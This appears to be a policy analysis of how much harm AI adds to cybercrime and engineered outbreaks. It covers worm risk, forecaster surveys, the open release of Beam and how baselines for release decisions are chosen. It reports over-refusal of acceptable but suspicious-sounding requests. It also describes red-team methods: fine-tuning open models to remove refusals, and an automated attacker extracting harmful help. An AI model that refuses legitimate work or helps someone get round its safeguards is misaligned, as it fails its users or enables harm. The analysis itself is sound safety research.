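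The division of the $500 billion is also weakly supported. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the ten amounts to fit the total. They assign $155 billion to two types of attack that consist largely of ransomware. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware victims worldwide paid $813 million in 2024, and in their small-company model the total damage is about five times the ransom. Multiplying these figures suggests worldwide ransomware damage of about $4 billion. Some payments go undetected and large companies may have higher recovery costs, but these factors would have to account for a nearly fortyfold difference between $4 billion and $155 billion.

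The conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion a year is much more reliable than the $67.9 billion figure, because it holds across the whole range of estimates for the cost of cybercrime. The team points out that it would hold even if defensive AI cancelled all the harm added by the two lowest tiers. But that test leaves out the attacks that would have happened without any AI. Defensive AI could prevent some of those too, and a 14% cut in the original $500 billion would cancel the entire increase.

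Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete the simulated attack at all within a fixed computing budget, whatever the dollar figure. The budget has to be fixed because a model that always fails on a small budget might succeed if it could run for longer.

### Why there is no figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological attacks but stopped before producing a number. Many of their inputs for cyberattacks are also guesses, but researchers can eventually correct bad guesses using crime surveys, insurance claims and simulated networks. There have been almost no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can give estimates with ranges, but nobody can check those estimates against real events.

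Biology also has no equivalent of the simulated company network. Models already score near the maximum on some planning tests, but there are few agreed tests for the hands-on stages. Anthropic's trials with biologists come closest to covering the whole process, but outsiders can't repeat them.

The team instead describes what a future threshold would need. A panel of experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage that now holds attackers back, and a simulation would combine their estimates into an increase in the overall chance of success. A model would cross the threshold if that increase exceeded a set ratio, such as a doubling, at the 90th percentile of the results. With a doubling as the ratio, a one in ten chance that AI had more than doubled an attacker's chance of success would be enough to trigger safeguards.

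### Computer worms as a tail risk

Most of the harm in these cyber models comes from many separate crimes, but a worm, a program that spreads between computers on its own, can do great damage in a single event. Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that two major worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost roughly $1 billion and $10 billion. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and the makers of NotPetya tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think either worm could have cost around $100 billion without those limits.

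Both worms relied on attack tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. Attackers put the tools to use within about two months, which suggests that the tools had been the hard part. Halstead and Righetti call such tools "elite exploits", meaning that they work against widely used software, give the attacker extensive control, and spread without anyone having to click on anything. The experts they surveyed broadly agreed that developing an elite exploit is much harder than the rest of the work, often by a factor of ten or more. If AI removed that obstacle, many people who can't build worms now might be able to.

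The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, with 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters in each round. They estimated the damage from worms in 2026 under two scenarios. In the baseline, AI improved no further, so the comparison is with the AI of 2025 rather than no AI. In the other scenario, an AI model enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work, and anyone could download the model without safeguards.

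The median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage roughly tripled in the second scenario. Median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti also built a simple model from attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the likely damage. It gave an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, counting only the first major attack.

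The two approaches debated below SaferAI's account gave broadly consistent results. This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because the same respondents supplied estimates for both methods and had all read an early version of the same report.

The historical record suggests lower numbers. If expected damage rose to $20 billion, for instance, the baseline would have been between $4 billion and $10 billion a year. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, or $1.2 billion a year when spread over 2017 to 2025. The respondents could still be right, since nine years is too short to show how often a $100 billion worm would occur. But both their baseline and the increase depend heavily on events that haven't happened.

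These results also assume that the capability is widely available. For example, if AI would add $15 billion in expected damage under that condition, and the condition has a 30% chance of being met in a given year, the expected addition for that year is $4.5 billion. The median expert thought AI would reach the required level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because Mythos is much better at developing exploits than earlier models. They did not think the condition had been met by July 2026, since no version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards was public, but they could not rule out that an open-weight model of similar ability would meet it.

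The median respondent expected both safeguards on a closed model and a four-month head start for vetted defenders before an open release to reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months would be long enough. Respondents also thought skilled attackers could get around safeguards that stopped less skilled ones. Their ability to do so matters less here than it would for espionage, because much of the added danger comes from moderately skilled hackers who could not otherwise build a worm.

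It would be harder for AI to make an attack on the power grid feasible. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines an attack that causes $100 billion in damage, either by physically destroying critical equipment or by starting and sustaining a spreading blackout. For both routes, the main limit appears to be the attackers' capacity to carry out the whole operation, rather than any single difficult technical step. A model that could write elite exploits would therefore probably raise the risk of a catastrophic worm much more than that of a week-long blackout, and a developer that tested only for exploit writing would learn little about the danger to the grid.

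## Outbreak forecasts and a comparison with cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues gave no figure for biological harm because nobody could check one against real events. Other researchers have asked forecasters to estimate the most important input to such a figure, the yearly chance of a human-caused outbreak. Multiplying that chance by the cost of an outbreak gives an expected yearly loss that can be compared with the cost of cybercrime, but the result varies enormously with the assumed size of the outbreak.

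### Forecasts before and after the laboratory trial

In August 2025, the team behind the trial with 153 novices approached the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. The institute surveyed 77 people before the results came in. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe them as 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Each predicted what share of the novices would complete all three core tasks.

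| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert's forecast fell between those of the other two groups. The median respondent expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no significant difference. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, so the gap between the groups could be partly due to chance.

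The same people estimated the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. A quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers covered a 200-fold range. The 15 respondents who had predicted the trial best gave a median of 0.18%, not very different from the rest.

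Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The answers also moved much closer together, although reading each other's forecasts may have caused this without anyone knowing more.

Respondents lowered their estimates of outbreak risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, even though they had overestimated the AI group's success fivefold. One likely reason is that they were considering outbreaks caused by states, trained scientists and laboratory accidents as well as by novices. Parry and colleagues found that respondents cut their estimates of what novices could do in a laboratory by more than they cut their estimates of outbreak risk. Another reason may be that the trial tested models from 2025,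 while the forecast was for 2028.

The institute then asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. Respondents' median estimate therefore slightly more than doubled when AI made laboratory success five times as likely, which is consistent with laboratory skill being one obstacle among several.

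### From probabilities to dollars

The lower of two useful estimates of an outbreak's cost is $1 trillion, the figure in the survey's definition. That is close to the minimum for a qualifying outbreak. If each death is valued at about $8.75 million, a figure the US Federal Emergency Management Agency has used, 100,000 deaths come to $875 billion before any economic damage.

The higher price is $16 trillion, an estimate of what COVID-19 cost the United States alone. *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”* (Cutler and Summers, 2020) adds $7.6 trillion in lost output, $4.4 trillion for 625,000 deaths, $2.6 trillion for lasting illness and $1.6 trillion for anxiety and depression. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, redid the sum with later data in *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022) and again got about $16 trillion, with a range of $10 trillion to $22 trillion.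 Its total includes far less lost output and more harm to mental health.

The table applies both prices to the median forecasts and compares the results with the $500 billion a year that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate for cybercrime.

| | Outbreak costs $1 trillion | Outbreak costs $16 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss at 0.3% | $3 billion | $48 billion |
| Added if the chance rises to 0.7% | $4 billion | $64 billion |
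| Same sum as a rise in cybercrime costs | 0.8% | 12.8% |
| Added if the chance rises to 1.3% | $10 billion | $160 billion |
| Same sum as a rise in cybercrime costs | 2% | 32% |

Total losses from cybercrime are more than 160 times the expected loss from $1 trillion outbreaks and about ten times the expected loss from outbreaks on the scale of COVID-19.

The order can reverse when the two are ranked by the harm AI adds. Suppose AI raises the cost of cybercrime by 5%, or $25 billion a year, and raises the chance of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. AI then adds about six times as much expected harm through cybercrime as through outbreaks if an outbreak costs $1 trillion, but less than half as much if one costs $16 trillion. If AI instead adds the $68 billion in cybercrime costs that Anterola and colleagues calculated for unrestricted public access to Mythos Preview, cybercrime stays slightly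 ahead even if an outbreak costs $16 trillion.

The percentage rise also depends on the cost of cybercrime, which is uncertain. An extra $64 billion would be a 64% rise if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, the low end of the estimate's interval, and a 6.4% rise if it costs $1 trillion. Cybercrime also has rare disasters, such as the computer worms GovAI has modelled, and an estimate for an ordinary year mostly leaves them out.

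### What each price includes

The $500 billion and $16 trillion estimates measure different things. The cybercrime estimate covers the whole world but leaves out victims' distress, while the COVID-19 estimate covers one country and includes both distress and a monetary value for each death.

Scaling the American figure of $16 trillion up to the whole world raises the estimated harm from biology. Multiplying it by 3.8, as Lukosiute and colleagues did with American cybercrime losses, gives about $61 trillion per outbreak. A rise in the annual chance of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7% would then add $243 billion a year, nearly half the cost of cybercrime. This estimate is very rough, since countries suffered differently and analysts usually put a lower dollar value on health losses in poorer ones.

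Correcting for the difference in the kinds of harm counted has the opposite effect. IFP put lost American output at only $1.3 trillion to $2.4 trillion. Scaled to the world, lost output alone would put the added harm at $20 billion to $36 billion a year, equal to a 4% to 7% rise in cybercrime costs. Lost output may be the closest match to the losses in the cybercrime estimate, but it leaves out deaths, the main reason to fear an outbreak.

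Even analysts who assign a dollar value to deaths use different values. The survey treated 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $1 trillion, or $10 million each, and Cutler and Summers used $7 million. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a newer project in which leading AI models forecast harm from human-caused epidemics and from cyber incidents on a common scale. One of its thresholds is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which implies $2.2 million per death. A common scale removes one obstacle to comparing the two fields, but the project covers harm from AI-related incidents, and some of that harm might have happened without AI.

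The size of a typical outbreak is also a poor guide to the average. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) compared several estimates of how many people an epidemic kills once it has taken hold. Most of the averages were between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. When Righetti excluded epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Much of the expected harm therefore comes from epidemics far worse than COVID-19, and the probability of such epidemics is especially hard to judge.

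### A model of attacks by individuals

Righetti also built a model of the added risk, instead of asking for a direct estimate. It covers only individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic. The model multiplies together the number of people with various levels of training, the share who could make a virus, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that the virus spreads, and the number of deaths if it does.

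Righetti then assumed that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory, and helped people plan an attack. In the model, the number of people able to make the virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. Righetti puts the increase at 12,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion, before any safeguards. AI would have to raise cybercrime costs by 20% to add as much harm.

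The central values imply a larger sum than $100 billion. An epidemic in the model kills 2.5 million people, so a rise in the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05% would add 22,500 expected deaths a year, worth almost $200 billion. The published figures appear to be the medians of 100,000 simulated results. Expected harm is an average, and a few enormous epidemics pull the average well above the median, so $100 billion is probably too low on the model's own assumptions.

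Those assumptions are uncertain, and the 90% range for deaths with AI's help runs from about 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave lower central estimates, in which AI's help raises expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. At $8.75 million per death, that increase amounts to about $53 billion a year in harm.

Righetti's model gives an increase of about 0.9 percentage points from lone attackers only, while the 77 forecasters gave 0.4 points for all human-caused outbreaks combined. Righetti assumed a more severe condition, which partly explains the difference. In Righetti's model, many more people could make a dangerous virus from start to finish and plan its use, while the forecasters imagined more novices passing three laboratory exercises. Righetti also assumed that some people would be more willing to try once they knew AI had improved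 their chances.

### Changes of belief and changes in the world

The $4 billion and $64 billion are differences between two beliefs, and the gain in novices' skill that the trial measures may not account for the whole difference. Someone who learned that AI had raised novices' success fivefold would probably also conclude that it helps trained scientists more than expected and that AI is advancing quickly in general. They would raise their outbreak forecast for all three reasons, so safeguards that stopped only novices from getting help would prevent less than the full amount. The 0.3% starting point is also for a world with AI, since respondents were forecasting for 2028 and knew that people would have AI models.

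People may also react less to a development than they predict beforehand. In an earlier study, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025.

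Yet the 77 people in the later survey gave a median of 0.3%. They were a different panel answering a slightly different question, so the two surveys don't prove that anyone ignored the news. But if experts had raised their forecasts as much as the earlier answers implied, the later median should have been well above 0.3%. The 0.7% could likewise overstate how much opinion will change.

Accidents also complicate the comparison, because the survey's definition of "human-caused" includes laboratory leaks as well as deliberate attacks. If a third of the 0.3% comes from accidents unrelated to AI, the $3 billion and $48 billion overstate the expected losses from deliberate attacks by half. The increase of 0.4 points would not change if accidents stayed constant. But AI might cause more accidents by drawing inexperienced people into laboratory work, and a classifier designed to catch attackers wouldn't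 necessarily prevent those accidents.

The largest reservation is that nobody has observed a fivefold gain. The combined estimate by Hong and colleagues was a 1.4-fold gain, and it was uncertain. If a gain of that size raised success from 5% to 7%, and outbreak risk rose linearly between the forecasters' answers, the risk would go from 0.3% to 0.34%. That would add $0.4 billion a year in expected costs if an outbreak cost $1 trillion, or $6.4 billion if it cost $16 trillion. Even the higher figure equals only a 1.3% rise in cybercrime costs.

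The forecasters didn't expect a fivefold gain soon. After seeing the results, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. Under the same linear assumption, an 11% success rate would add $1.2 billion or about $19 billion a year. But 7% may be too low for a trial run today, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that models' advice has improved. Forecasters have overestimated how well novices would do with AI and underestimated how well AI would do on the troubleshooting test.

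The earlier study also included a rare estimate of preventable harm. The median expert thought that the yearly risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. It would fall back to 0.4% if developers kept their models closed and resisted attempts to get around refusals, and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove almost 90% of the increase, a reduction worth $8.5 billion a year at the lower price and $136 billion at the higher one. No AI company could credit its own classifiers with the whole reduction, because the experts were also counting on checks by DNA suppliers.

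### Misuse in the open and uplift in the laboratory

Evidence about cyber misuse comes mostly from real attackers using models with safeguards on, while the best evidence on biology comes from paid volunteers using models with safety classifiers off. Comparing the two directly can badly distort a ranking of cyber and biological risks.

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI without safeguards would add $50 billion a year to losses from cybercrime and $60 billion to expected losses from outbreaks, and that safeguards prevent 80% of each. Incident reports would reflect only the remaining $10 billion of cyber harm, while a laboratory trial without safeguards would point to the full $60 billion of biological harm. Comparing the two would make biology seem six times as dangerous, although the true ratio is 1.2 with or without safeguards.

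A developer could misjudge its safeguards in either field. If it saw only $10 billion of cyber harm, it might decide that its cyber limits were unnecessary, even though they were preventing another $40 billion. In biology, it might use the $60 billion to justify a further restriction, even though existing safeguards had already reduced the remaining harm to $12 billion. To decide whether to change a safeguard, it needs to estimate the harm with and without that safeguard.

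Cybercrime and attempts to start an epidemic differ even more in number than in the safeguards against them. Many thousands of criminals try to break into networks or deceive people every year, so investigators can study how AI changes their methods and may also be able to study how it changes their results. Attempts to start an epidemic are so rare that researchers have to recruit participants for trials, and those trials don't measure how many people would want to misuse the skill. Outbreak forecasters estimate that number by judgement.

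Counts of detected misuse don't show how common cyber misuse is relative to biological misuse. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, writes that Anthropic's five biology cases intensified the debate over slowing AI progress. Those cases can't be compared directly with the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, a number about 170 times as large, because each case is an investigation that the company chose to publish, and one involved dozens of scientists.

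Developers' counts of cyber misuse are probably too low, since they miss careful attackers and those who use other companies' models. The biology trial could overstate the risk, because it gave participants a ready-made laboratory and models without classifiers, but it could also understate it, because it tested only beginners with models that are now out of date.

Researchers could make the biological and cyber evidence easier to compare. A future laboratory trial could add a third group that uses models with their classifiers on, and the difference between the two AI groups would show how much uplift the classifiers remove. In cybersecurity, teams could attack simulated networks using the same model with and without its safeguards. Both experiments would measure preventable uplift in the same way. To convert that uplift into preventable harm, researchers would still need to estimate how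 many people would attempt an attack, and in biology that estimate would remain a forecast.

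## Open-weight release decisions and the choice of baseline

The developer of an open-weight model has to choose a baseline before releasing the weights, because it can't undo the release. In October 2026, Reflection AI released the weights of Beam, its first open model, after concluding that Beam added no material risk beyond that already posed by other open models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls this approach a marginal risk framework, an idea that Kapoor and colleagues developed for open models in 2024.

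### Beam against a model already available

In biology, Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, a much larger model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026. It recruited 20 people with no background in science or technology and at most an undergraduate education. Ten used Beam and ten used K3, without knowing which model they had. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, with only the model to help. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert scored the plans on 14 indicators and on how many stages each plan got through.

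| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Highest score | about 4 | 56 |

Reflection saw a slight safety advantage for Beam, but one person earned about 85% of the K3 group's points. Without that person, the group's mean would have been about 1.1. The company acknowledges that the difference was not statistically significant, the trial covered only one virus, and nobody checked whether the plans would work in a laboratory. It treated the trial as one piece of evidence among several and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

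Reflection also concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't establish this, because it had no group that used only the internet. It does suggest most beginners would score no points in five hours with either model. But a median of zero isn't reassuring if one novice in ten can make substantial progress, and ten people are too few to rule that out. If 30% of novices could score some points with Beam, a group of ten would still have about a 15% chance of including at most one of them.

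Beam's low scores could also reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. In Reflection's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 83% of harmful requests about biological weapons, compared with 63% for K3. On written questions about practical work with human pathogens, Beam scored 61% and K3 60%, about twice the 31% that Reflection gives as a reference for experts. K3 was well ahead in general molecular biology. Anyone who downloads Beam can retrain it to stop refusing, so its knowledge is a better guide to the risk than its refusals.

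OpenAI took this into account before releasing its open model gpt-oss in 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, acted as a well-funded attacker and trained the model to comply with dangerous requests and to do better at biology and hacking. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, with little loss of ability. On SecureBio's biology tests, the retrained model scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open model already available. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability. They had not retrained the rival models in the same way, so they probably overstated the gap.

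The AI company Thinking Machines also used existing open models as the baseline for its Inkling models, but it added a study of worst-case retraining and tests by four outside organisations. Reflection reports no test of a Beam model retrained for misuse. This is a more serious gap than the small number of participants, because retraining the model is the first thing a determined attacker would do.

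### The cyber assessment and the decision to release

To assess cyber risk, Reflection gave Beam 50 hacking challenges from the security-testing company Irregular. Beam solved nine of the 14 easy ones, about half of the 21 medium ones and a few of the 14 hard ones, but not the one expert challenge. The two best open models solved 31 of the 50. In a separate evaluation by Irregular, Beam succeeded in 43% to 60% of attempts at individual tasks, depending on the category, but completed no attack from start to finish. Irregular judged that Beam did not materially change the cyber threat.

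Reflection warns that better supporting software could substantially raise Beam's scores, and that isolated challenges are a poor substitute for attacks on defended networks. Another testing company, Gray Swan, tested Beam's safeguards with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts to extract each piece of harmful help. The attacker succeeded in fewer than half of the biology scenarios but in most of the cyber ones.

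Reflection rated Beam's cyber and biological risks as "Limited". Under its rules, this means the model does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence or widen the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. Reflection also considered the practical barriers to biological misuse and the benefit of an open release to cyber defenders. It released Beam on 16 October (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*) and published the technical report in November, when the weights could no longer be withdrawn.

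K3 was a permissive baseline. Forkast reports that K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Anterola and colleagues proposed requiring stronger safeguards once a model could complete such an attack at all on a fixed computing budget. K3 appears to reach that threshold, yet three months after its launch, Reflection judged Beam acceptable by a standard that included K3.

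A model can also add harm without being more capable than the baseline. Beam has less than a fifth of K3's parameters, and Reflection says Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of many models in its class. If attackers can run it more cheaply, they may make more attempts, and capability tests don't measure that increase. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* calls a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and the company also considered whether Inkling would make existing capabilities easier to use.

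### Baselines in company rules and California law

OpenAI's baseline can move if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may then adjust its own requirements, but it must confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

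These rules date from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting them (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but OpenAI still used the existing rules to classify GPT-6 Astra in September.

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold applies when a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company measures that harm against a world without generative AI, so a competitor's release does not raise the baseline. But that world is further in the past each year, so analysts increasingly have to imagine what attackers would be doing without generative AI.

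Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, from February 2026, has no cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues note that an earlier version had put off setting one and that version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic still blocks a great deal of cyber work, and its rule on searching for software flaws uses other widely available models as the baseline. Because the policy has no cyber threshold, Anthropic could loosen those limits without breaking a published commitment.

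California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that exceeds the law's thresholds for casualties or damage. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't use this exclusion merely because a rival's model provides the same information.

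But the law leaves most of the detail to developers, who must publish their own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers face fines of up to $1 million each time they violate their frameworks. A developer that writes a moving baseline into its framework could apparently comply while accepting more and more risk.

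### How small increases add up

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks and found that several measure risk relative to competitors, which they warn "could enable collective weakening of standards over time". Suppose a type of attack causes $100 billion in harm a year, and each of ten successive models adds 5% to the level reached with the previous one. A regulator objects to any release that adds more than $10 billion. If each model is compared with the previous one, the regulator objects to none of them, although together they raise the annual harm by about $63 billion.

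| Release | Harm added over the previous model | Harm added since before the first release |
|---|---|---|
| First | $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Fifth | $6.1 billion | $27.6 billion |
| Tenth | $7.8 billion | $62.9 billion |

No single release comes close to the $10 billion limit, but the ten releases together add 63%. A developer could honestly report each time that its model made little difference.

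This drift would not occur if developers released only models that were no more useful to attackers than the best one available. On most of Reflection's tests, Beam was no better than the leading open models, so it was at most a small step. Drift comes from tolerating small increases and from failing to detect them. If 20% of novices succeed with the old model and 21% with the new one, the relative increase is 5%. A trial would need more than 25,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, and Reflection had ten. A trial of that size could find "no material increase" even if the true increase were much larger than 5%.

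OpenAI's four conditions would slow the drift. The public acknowledgement is especially useful because it would let outsiders count the adjustments. But the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase has the same weakness as the $10 billion limit if the company assesses each adjustment separately. Staying more protective than a careless competitor isn't enough either, since that competitor may become more careless.

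### What one developer can prevent

The best argument for a moving baseline is that a developer's safeguard prevents only the harm attackers can't cause with other tools. If Reflection had withheld Beam, an attacker could have downloaded K3. The developer of the tenth model in the example can prevent at most $7.8 billion in harm by withholding it, because the other nine models are already public. Withholding the model would seem eight times as useful as it is if the baseline were a world without AI.

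Unlike a single developer, a regulator can set rules for many developers at once, so it has good reason to measure the total increase from a fixed date. In the example, a cap of $25 billion above the original level would have stopped the fifth release and every later one that added more. The cap would have to exist before the releases began, because imposing it after the tenth would not remove the models people had already downloaded.

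A fixed baseline has its own problems. OpenAI's biology threshold compares models with the tools of 2021. As AI improves, nearly every new model may exceed such a baseline by a wide margin, and the comparison would then no longer help a regulator tell a dangerous release from an ordinary one. Defences also change, so an increase in capability since 2021 may not mean an equal increase in harm. A regulator in California or Brussels also can't stop people from downloading weights that a company has already published in China.

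A regulator could reasonably use both baselines. The fixed baseline would show how far risk had risen and whether developers needed common limits, but a regulator who used it alone might impose restrictions that attackers could easily avoid. A comparison with current alternatives would show how much harm restricting a particular model would prevent, but on its own it would hide the gradual rise in risk.

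### Precaution when nobody can recall the model

The precautionary objection is that even a good estimate of today's added harm is not enough to justify a permanent release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight model policy, proposes basing how openly a model is released on how well the developer has shown it to be safe.

Waiting for evidence of harm works poorly when the harm is a rare disaster. Stelling and colleagues observe that aviation and nuclear power became safer by learning from accidents, but an engineered pandemic might leave no chance to apply the lesson. Years without such a pandemic would also be weak evidence that the risk is low.

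Invented figures can illustrate the value of being able to withdraw a model. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model would add $10 billion a year in expected harm from pandemics, and a 95% chance that it would add none. If the weights are public and remain useful to attackers for five years, the expected harm is $2.5 billion. If the developer hosts the model itself, runs a laboratory trial and withdraws the model after a year if the trial finds added risk, the expected harm is $0.5 billion, so the ability to withdraw the model is worth $2 billion.

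That value disappears if a competitor publishes an equally capable open model after one year, since attackers would switch to it. The precautionary argument is therefore strongest for the first open model to reach a dangerous level of capability and weaker for later ones. This makes the argument weaker for Beam, at least in areas where K3 was already as capable.

Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimates that the gap between open and closed models, or between Chinese and American ones, has shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. A shorter gap reduces the benefit of one company's restraint and leaves less time to prepare defences before open models catch up.

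When the evidence is weak, the decision depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. The US government's 2024 report on open weights called for significant evidence of risk before restricting a release, while *Beyond the Binary* calls on developers to demonstrate safety. A trial with 20 people would not meet either standard. In biology, where a mistake could be catastrophic and permanent, the case for putting the burden on the developer is strong if its model is the first to reach a new level of capability. The case is much weaker if it only matches models people have already downloaded.

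### What strict safeguards cost

Precaution also harms people, though they are harder to identify. In Reflection's tests, Beam answered 81.5% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. It answered 88% of the clearly harmless ones but only 71% of acceptable requests that sounded suspicious, which resemble much of what security professionals and disease researchers ask. These are test questions, many from people deliberately trying to get around the safeguards, so the figures don't show how often real users are refused. Beam refused only 2.3% of a sample of 100,000 ordinary chatbot requests.

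Training involves a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. At one stage, the version of Beam that Reflection used to teach safe behaviour became 8% better at the first but 10.5% worse at the second. A later stage reversed more than half of the gain and most of the loss. Better models can reduce the trade-off. When Reflection enlarged this teaching model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, mistaken refusals fell by nearly half, while performance on harmful requests fell by 3%.

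Refusals mostly hinder people who follow the rules. A hospital's security team may depend on one approved provider, while a criminal whose request is refused can download K3. *Moonshot's Red Queen*, a commentary on K3's release, argues that once open models have nearly caught up, withholding capabilities from well-meaning users may be the larger risk. The argument is persuasive for finding and fixing software flaws, where defenders need tools at least as good as the attackers'. It is less persuasive for the most dangerous biological work, because a vaccine researcher with a better model can't quickly protect everyone from a new virus.

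Keeping weights closed has a drawback too, because it limits outside safety research. Outside researchers can inspect an open model, test its weaknesses and develop better safeguards, which Reflection gives as a reason for releasing Beam. A closed model's developer can offer selected researchers some of this access, but the developer chooses who receives it.

### When to stop tightening

These arguments imply that a company should keep tightening safeguards as long as the next step would prevent more harm than the benefit it would destroy. The company should judge each step separately, because the safeguards as a whole can do more good than harm even when the last step does not. The table gives invented yearly figures for a company that hosts a model with cyber capabilities.

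| Next step | Extra harm prevented | Extra benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse openly malicious requests | $500 million | $20 million |
| Limit high-risk work to verified users | $200 million | $120 million |
| Limit all security work to verified users | $60 million | $300 million |

The company should take only the first two steps, because the third would cost $240 million more than it saves. The three together still look worthwhile because they would prevent $760 million in harm at a cost of $440 million.

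If a competitor then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, nine in ten attackers might switch to it. The three steps would then prevent only $50 million, $20 million and $6 million in harm, and the company acting alone should keep only the first. A regulator that can bind both companies should still require the first two. The same rule can justify looser safeguards for a company acting alone than for the whole industry, which is how reasonable decisions by individual developers can produce drift.

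The rule is hard to apply because both the harm AI adds and the benefit lost are hard to measure. Estimates of the harm AI adds to cybercrime vary several-fold, and estimates for biology depend on forecasts that nobody can check. A developer can count blocked requests, but it can't see the experiments that researchers abandoned or the flaws that a security team would have found. If people demand proof of the harm but accept guesses about the benefit, or the reverse, their conclusion will match the view they started with.

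Even with perfect estimates of harms and benefits, governments would still have to decide how much weight to give each. A government may accept $2 in lost benefits to avoid $1 in expected harm from a pandemic. It should state that extra weight openly and apply it to both biological and cyber disasters, so that others can see how much of a restriction is based on evidence and how much on caution. The company releasing the model is a poor judge of whether the benefits justify the harm, since it gains customers from a release while other people bear most of the harm.

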